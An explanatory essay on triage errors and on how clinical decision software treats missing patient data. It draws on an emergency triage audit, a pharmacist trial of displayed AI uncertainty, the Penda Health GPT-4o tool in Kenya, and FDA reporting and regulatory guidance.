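By this standard, nurses chose the wrong level in 32.2% of visits. They rated 28.9% of patients too urgent (over-triage) and 3.3% not urgent enough (under-triage). Despite this strong lean towards caution, they put about a third of the patients who needed critical treatment at level III or below. If only the larger errors count, over-triage falls to 7.0% of visits and under-triage to 1.1%.

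The standard relies on hindsight, so some of these ratings were reasonable given what the nurse knew, and some patients got worse only after triage. The audit also didn't cover a newer version of the scale, which has been available to the hospitals since 2023.

Nurses under-triaged Black patients 18.5% more often than White patients, and Black men 41% more often than White women, after adjustment for vital signs and other differences. The risk of under-triage was 37% higher for patients who had recently been in intensive care, and 30% higher for those taking insulin or sulfonylureas, diabetes drugs that can cause dangerously low blood sugar. In 11,984 of the under-triaged level III visits, staff gave concentrated dextrose, the treatment for low blood sugar, and more than half of those patients were taking one of these drugs. Sax and colleagues suggest flagging such facts for the triage nurse,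 which a hospital can do only if it has them on record.

The 3.3% is a poor benchmark for published results on AI triage, because researchers define errors differently. Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, tested two versions of a language-model triage tool on 10,030 emergency cases from Boston. They treated the level in the hospital's records as correct, even if the nurse had made a mistake. The plain version under-triaged 13.1% of cases and over-triaged 29.5%. Adding rules more than doubled under-triage, to 29.8%, but reduced over-triage only slightly, to 27.4%. Accepting more missed cases therefore doesn't always reduce over-triage by much.

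### Raising urgency when the record is thin

Suppose software moves a patient up one level whenever it has no medical history for them. The audit allows a rough estimate of the burden this would add. Sax and colleagues report how many patients belonged to Kaiser's health plan, but not which visits lacked a history. Non-membership can stand in for a missing history, because about 85% of non-members' visits lacked a score for long-term illness, which Kaiser calculates from its own records.

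The calculation also assumes that moving up one level corrects every under-triaged visit, that nurses otherwise rate patients as they did before, and that the audit's definition of under-triage is right. It counts the few patients already at level I as moved up, although level I is the highest level. For comparison, the table applies the same one-level rise to everyone and to two groups with a known risk.

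| Who moves up a level | Visits moved up | Under-triaged visits among them | Moved up per miss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5,315,176 | 176,131 | 30 |
| Non-members (history missing) | 1,033,577 | 38,085 | 27 |
| Patients on insulin or a sulfonylurea | 533,872 | 24,897 | 21 |
| Patients in intensive care in the past 30 days | 41,512 | 2,366 | 18 |

The rule would move up 27 patients for each miss it prevented. Of the other 26, nurses had rated about 15 correctly and had already rated about 11 as more urgent than they were. About a third of the under-triaged visits in the whole audit were serious errors. If the same is true of non-members, the rule would move up about 83 patients for each serious miss it prevented.

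A missing history is also a weak signal. Moving every patient up would mean moving 30 for each miss caught, and moving up just those without a history is only slightly more efficient. Targeting patients with recorded risks is more efficient but catches fewer of the misses. Recent intensive care accounts for only 1.3% of misses, compared with 22% for non-membership.

By the usual threshold reasoning, the rule is worthwhile if a miss is more than 26 times as bad as a needless move up, or 82 times if only serious misses count. But those ratios assume that every needless move does the same harm, and in a queue each move does more harm as more people are moved. If nurses had rated non-members much like everyone else, the rule would add about 630,000 visits to level II, which had 930,000. It would also move about 180,000 visits from level II to level I, which had 33,491 and is meant for people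 who need life-saving treatment at once. A patient in cardiac arrest would share the top level with many people who could safely wait. A sensible rule would move no one above level II, but the patients who belong in level II would still face a much longer queue.

Staff might also change what they record in response to the rule. A nurse who wants a patient seen sooner could leave the history blank, just as doctors may change which tests they order once they know how a score uses them.

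Nurses already use something close to a precautionary default for children with behavioural or mental-health complaints. They rate nearly all of these children ESI level II, according to ALiEM's *Mistriaging of Pediatric Mental Health Conditions with ESI*. In the study by Hoffmann and colleagues that it describes, nurses over-triaged 57% of 74,564 such visits and rated 34% correctly. The remaining visits, about 9%, were under-triaged, so the habit had not eliminated missed cases.

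Over-triage can mean unnecessary tests for the patient and a bill that arrives weeks later, as the physician Sanjay Basu (2026) points out in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*. Other patients wait longer. Sax and colleagues did not measure what happened to patients afterwards, so their audit can't show how much harm either kind of error did.

### Who has a thin record

Whether software treats missing data as normal or as a sign of risk, its errors most affect people with the least complete records. Take two groups of 1,000 people, each with 50 who have a serious illness that one test can detect. The test result is missing for 10% of the first group and 40% of the second, for reasons unrelated to the illness. If the software counts a missing result as normal, it misses 5 ill people in the first group and 20 in the second. If it counts a missing result as a sign of risk, it misses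 nobody but sends 95 healthy people in the first group and 380 in the second for a needless work-up.

In hospitals, data are often missing for social reasons. El Mir, de Sousa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Moving beyond the empty cell* that health data are almost never missing by chance. They give the example of overnight blood-sugar checks in intensive care. When a patient doesn't speak the staff's language, the check may require an interpreter, so it is easier to let the patient sleep. In American intensive-care data, English-speaking patients had their blood sugar measured 8% more often than other patients.

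Some patients leave before staff can record much. Indigenous Australians are almost four times as likely as other Australians to discharge themselves from intensive care against medical advice. People who do so have nearly 50% higher mortality over the next eight years. A model trained only on patients who stayed will tend to underestimate the risk for those who left.

El Mir and colleagues criticise imputation because it hides these causes by making the table look complete, and they want clinicians and affected communities to help interpret the gaps. That would help a developer decide what a missing value probably means, but the software would still need a default for a patient who arrives without a result.

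Disadvantaged patients don't always have fewer measurements. In the same intensive-care data, after adjustment for severity of illness, staff checked blood sugar 6% more often in Black patients and 11% more often in Hispanic patients than in White patients. A rule that raised a patient's estimated risk when a blood sugar reading was missing would therefore affect White patients slightly more often than Black patients. It would also affect patients who don't speak English more often than those who do. A developer has to check each input separately to find out whom a default affects.

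In the Kaiser audit, nurses under-triaged 3.7% of non-members and 3.2% of members, and over-triaged 39.3% of non-members and 26.4% of members. Adjusting for other differences narrowed the over-triage gap considerably, but non-members still had a higher risk of both errors. A default that always shifts the estimate in one direction can reduce one error only by increasing the other. Obtaining the missing history could reduce both, and many non-members presumably have a record with another hospital or insurer that Kaiser could request.

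### What clinicians do with stated uncertainty

Software can also leave the estimate unchanged and show the clinician how uncertain the estimate is. Few tools in use do this well. Most express uncertainty only as a single probability, such as a 31% risk, without giving a range or showing which inputs were missing. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know".

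A better display of uncertainty may not be enough. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, a 2026 review, reports that clinicians often struggle to interpret displayed uncertainty and may ignore it. Part of the problem is that a doctor can't tell from a single confidence score whether another test would help.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, another 2026 review, found only two studies that tested the effect of showing clinicians how certain the AI was. In one, the information improved diagnoses overall but made them worse when the AI was highly certain, perhaps because clinicians stopped checking the AI. In the other, explanations of the AI's low-certainty advice helped experts but not less experienced clinicians.

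*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 30 pharmacists. In each of 200 mock checks, a pharmacist compared a photograph of the pills in a bottle with a reference image and accepted or rejected the bottle. An AI gave advice on half of the checks. Fifteen pharmacists saw only whether the pills matched in features such as colour and shape. The other fifteen also saw a chart of 50 predictions, which spread out when the AI was unsure. The researchers chose the images so that the advice was wrong more often than it would be in practice.

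| Bottle and AI advice | Correct decisions, no uncertainty shown | Correct decisions, uncertainty shown |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI says reject | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI says accept | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI says accept | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI says reject | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Lester and colleagues emphasise the second row, where the chart seemed to protect pharmacists from dangerous advice. But each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, and the difference is between 25 correct decisions out of 30 with the chart and 23 without it. The evidence is stronger when both kinds of advice are combined. Pharmacists who saw the chart accepted 18 of 360 wrong drugs, and those who didn't accepted 34.

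The chart also made them reject more correctly filled bottles, 86 out of 1,140 compared with 52. That is about two needless rejections for each wrong drug they caught, which seems a good trade. However, 24% of the bottles in the trial contained the wrong drug, and the trade is worse where errors are rarer. In a pharmacy where only 1.5% of bottles contained the wrong drug, there would be about 44 needless rejections for each one caught, if the error rates stayed the same.

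This trial tested uncertainty about an image, not about missing data. A pharmacist who doubts the AI can look at the pills again. A triage nurse who is told that the software's assessment of a patient is uncertain may have nothing else to look at, unless the software also identifies the missing fact.

### Warnings in sixteen Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic records. The tool sends a clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which suggests diagnoses and treatments and points out gaps in the history and examination. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a safety net for errors in documentation and decisions. Most of its users are clinical officers, who are not doctors but diagnose and prescribe on their own.

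Michigan Public (2026) describes a case in which this worked as intended. The tool prompted a clinical officer named Njeri to listen to an infant's heart, which she said she would not otherwise have done. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. The warning identified a specific gap that she could fill within a minute with a stethoscope.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations from the 16 clinics between July and September 2024. They judged that GPT-4o gave potentially harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%), with major safety concerns in 37. Clinicians adopted this advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, or 58% in all, but acted on only 22% of the helpful advice. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result.

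Some of the tool's errors came from treating missing information as normal. In one example, GPT-4o stated that a patient had no signs of dehydration, although the notes didn't mention hydration. Failing to mention a critical possible diagnosis accounted for about a third of the harmful advice.

Inertia, rather than a preference for bad advice, may explain much of the gap between 58% and 22%. Clinicians changed nothing in 62% of consultations. When Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the major safety concerns, they found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who ignored that reply would still end up with the harmful plan, and would appear to have adopted the advice. Helpful advice counted as adopted only if the clinician changed something. If this explanation is right, clinicians are especially likely to leave a reassuring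 error uncorrected, because it doesn't require them to change anything.

Staff also reported losing confidence in the tool when its advice didn't fit the clinic. Some of this advice was for tests that the clinics couldn't do. Software that requests a test every time a result is missing would probably also lose staff's confidence in places with few tests.

A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. By then, the tool showed a red alert when it classified something in the notes as wrong or harmful. Physicians reviewed the advice accompanying 1,000 of these alerts and rated 92% of it as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers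 thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes, and the typical consultation still took 11 minutes. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. These results are consistent with a modest benefit but don't establish one. The trial also didn't report results separately for alerts about missing information, so it can't show whether warnings like Njeri's are more useful than the rest.

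### What guidelines and regulators ask

Official texts mostly ask developers to disclose how they handle missing inputs. The *TRIPOD+AI Checklist*, part of a 2024 guideline for reporting studies of prediction models, asks developers to describe how users should assess and handle poor-quality or unavailable inputs when a clinic uses the model. The guideline is for writing papers, so a developer could satisfy this item by stating that the software counts every missing test as normal. The item also applies only to studies that develop a model, although a hospital testing someone else's model may have very different gaps in its records.

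In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January. According to a summary in the National Law Review, exempt software should describe its inputs and the quality of its data, explain its limitations in plain language, and give clinicians enough information about the patient to review the basis for a recommendation themselves. Information about the individual patient could show a nurse that the patient's lactate is missing, which a general description of the inputs would not.

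The exemption is unlikely to cover much emergency triage software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA doubts whether clinicians can independently review a recommendation when a decision is time-critical, though the agency still hasn't defined "time-critical". The guidance also covers only software for health professionals, so it doesn't address chatbots that advise patients directly, where no clinician is present to notice what the patient left out.
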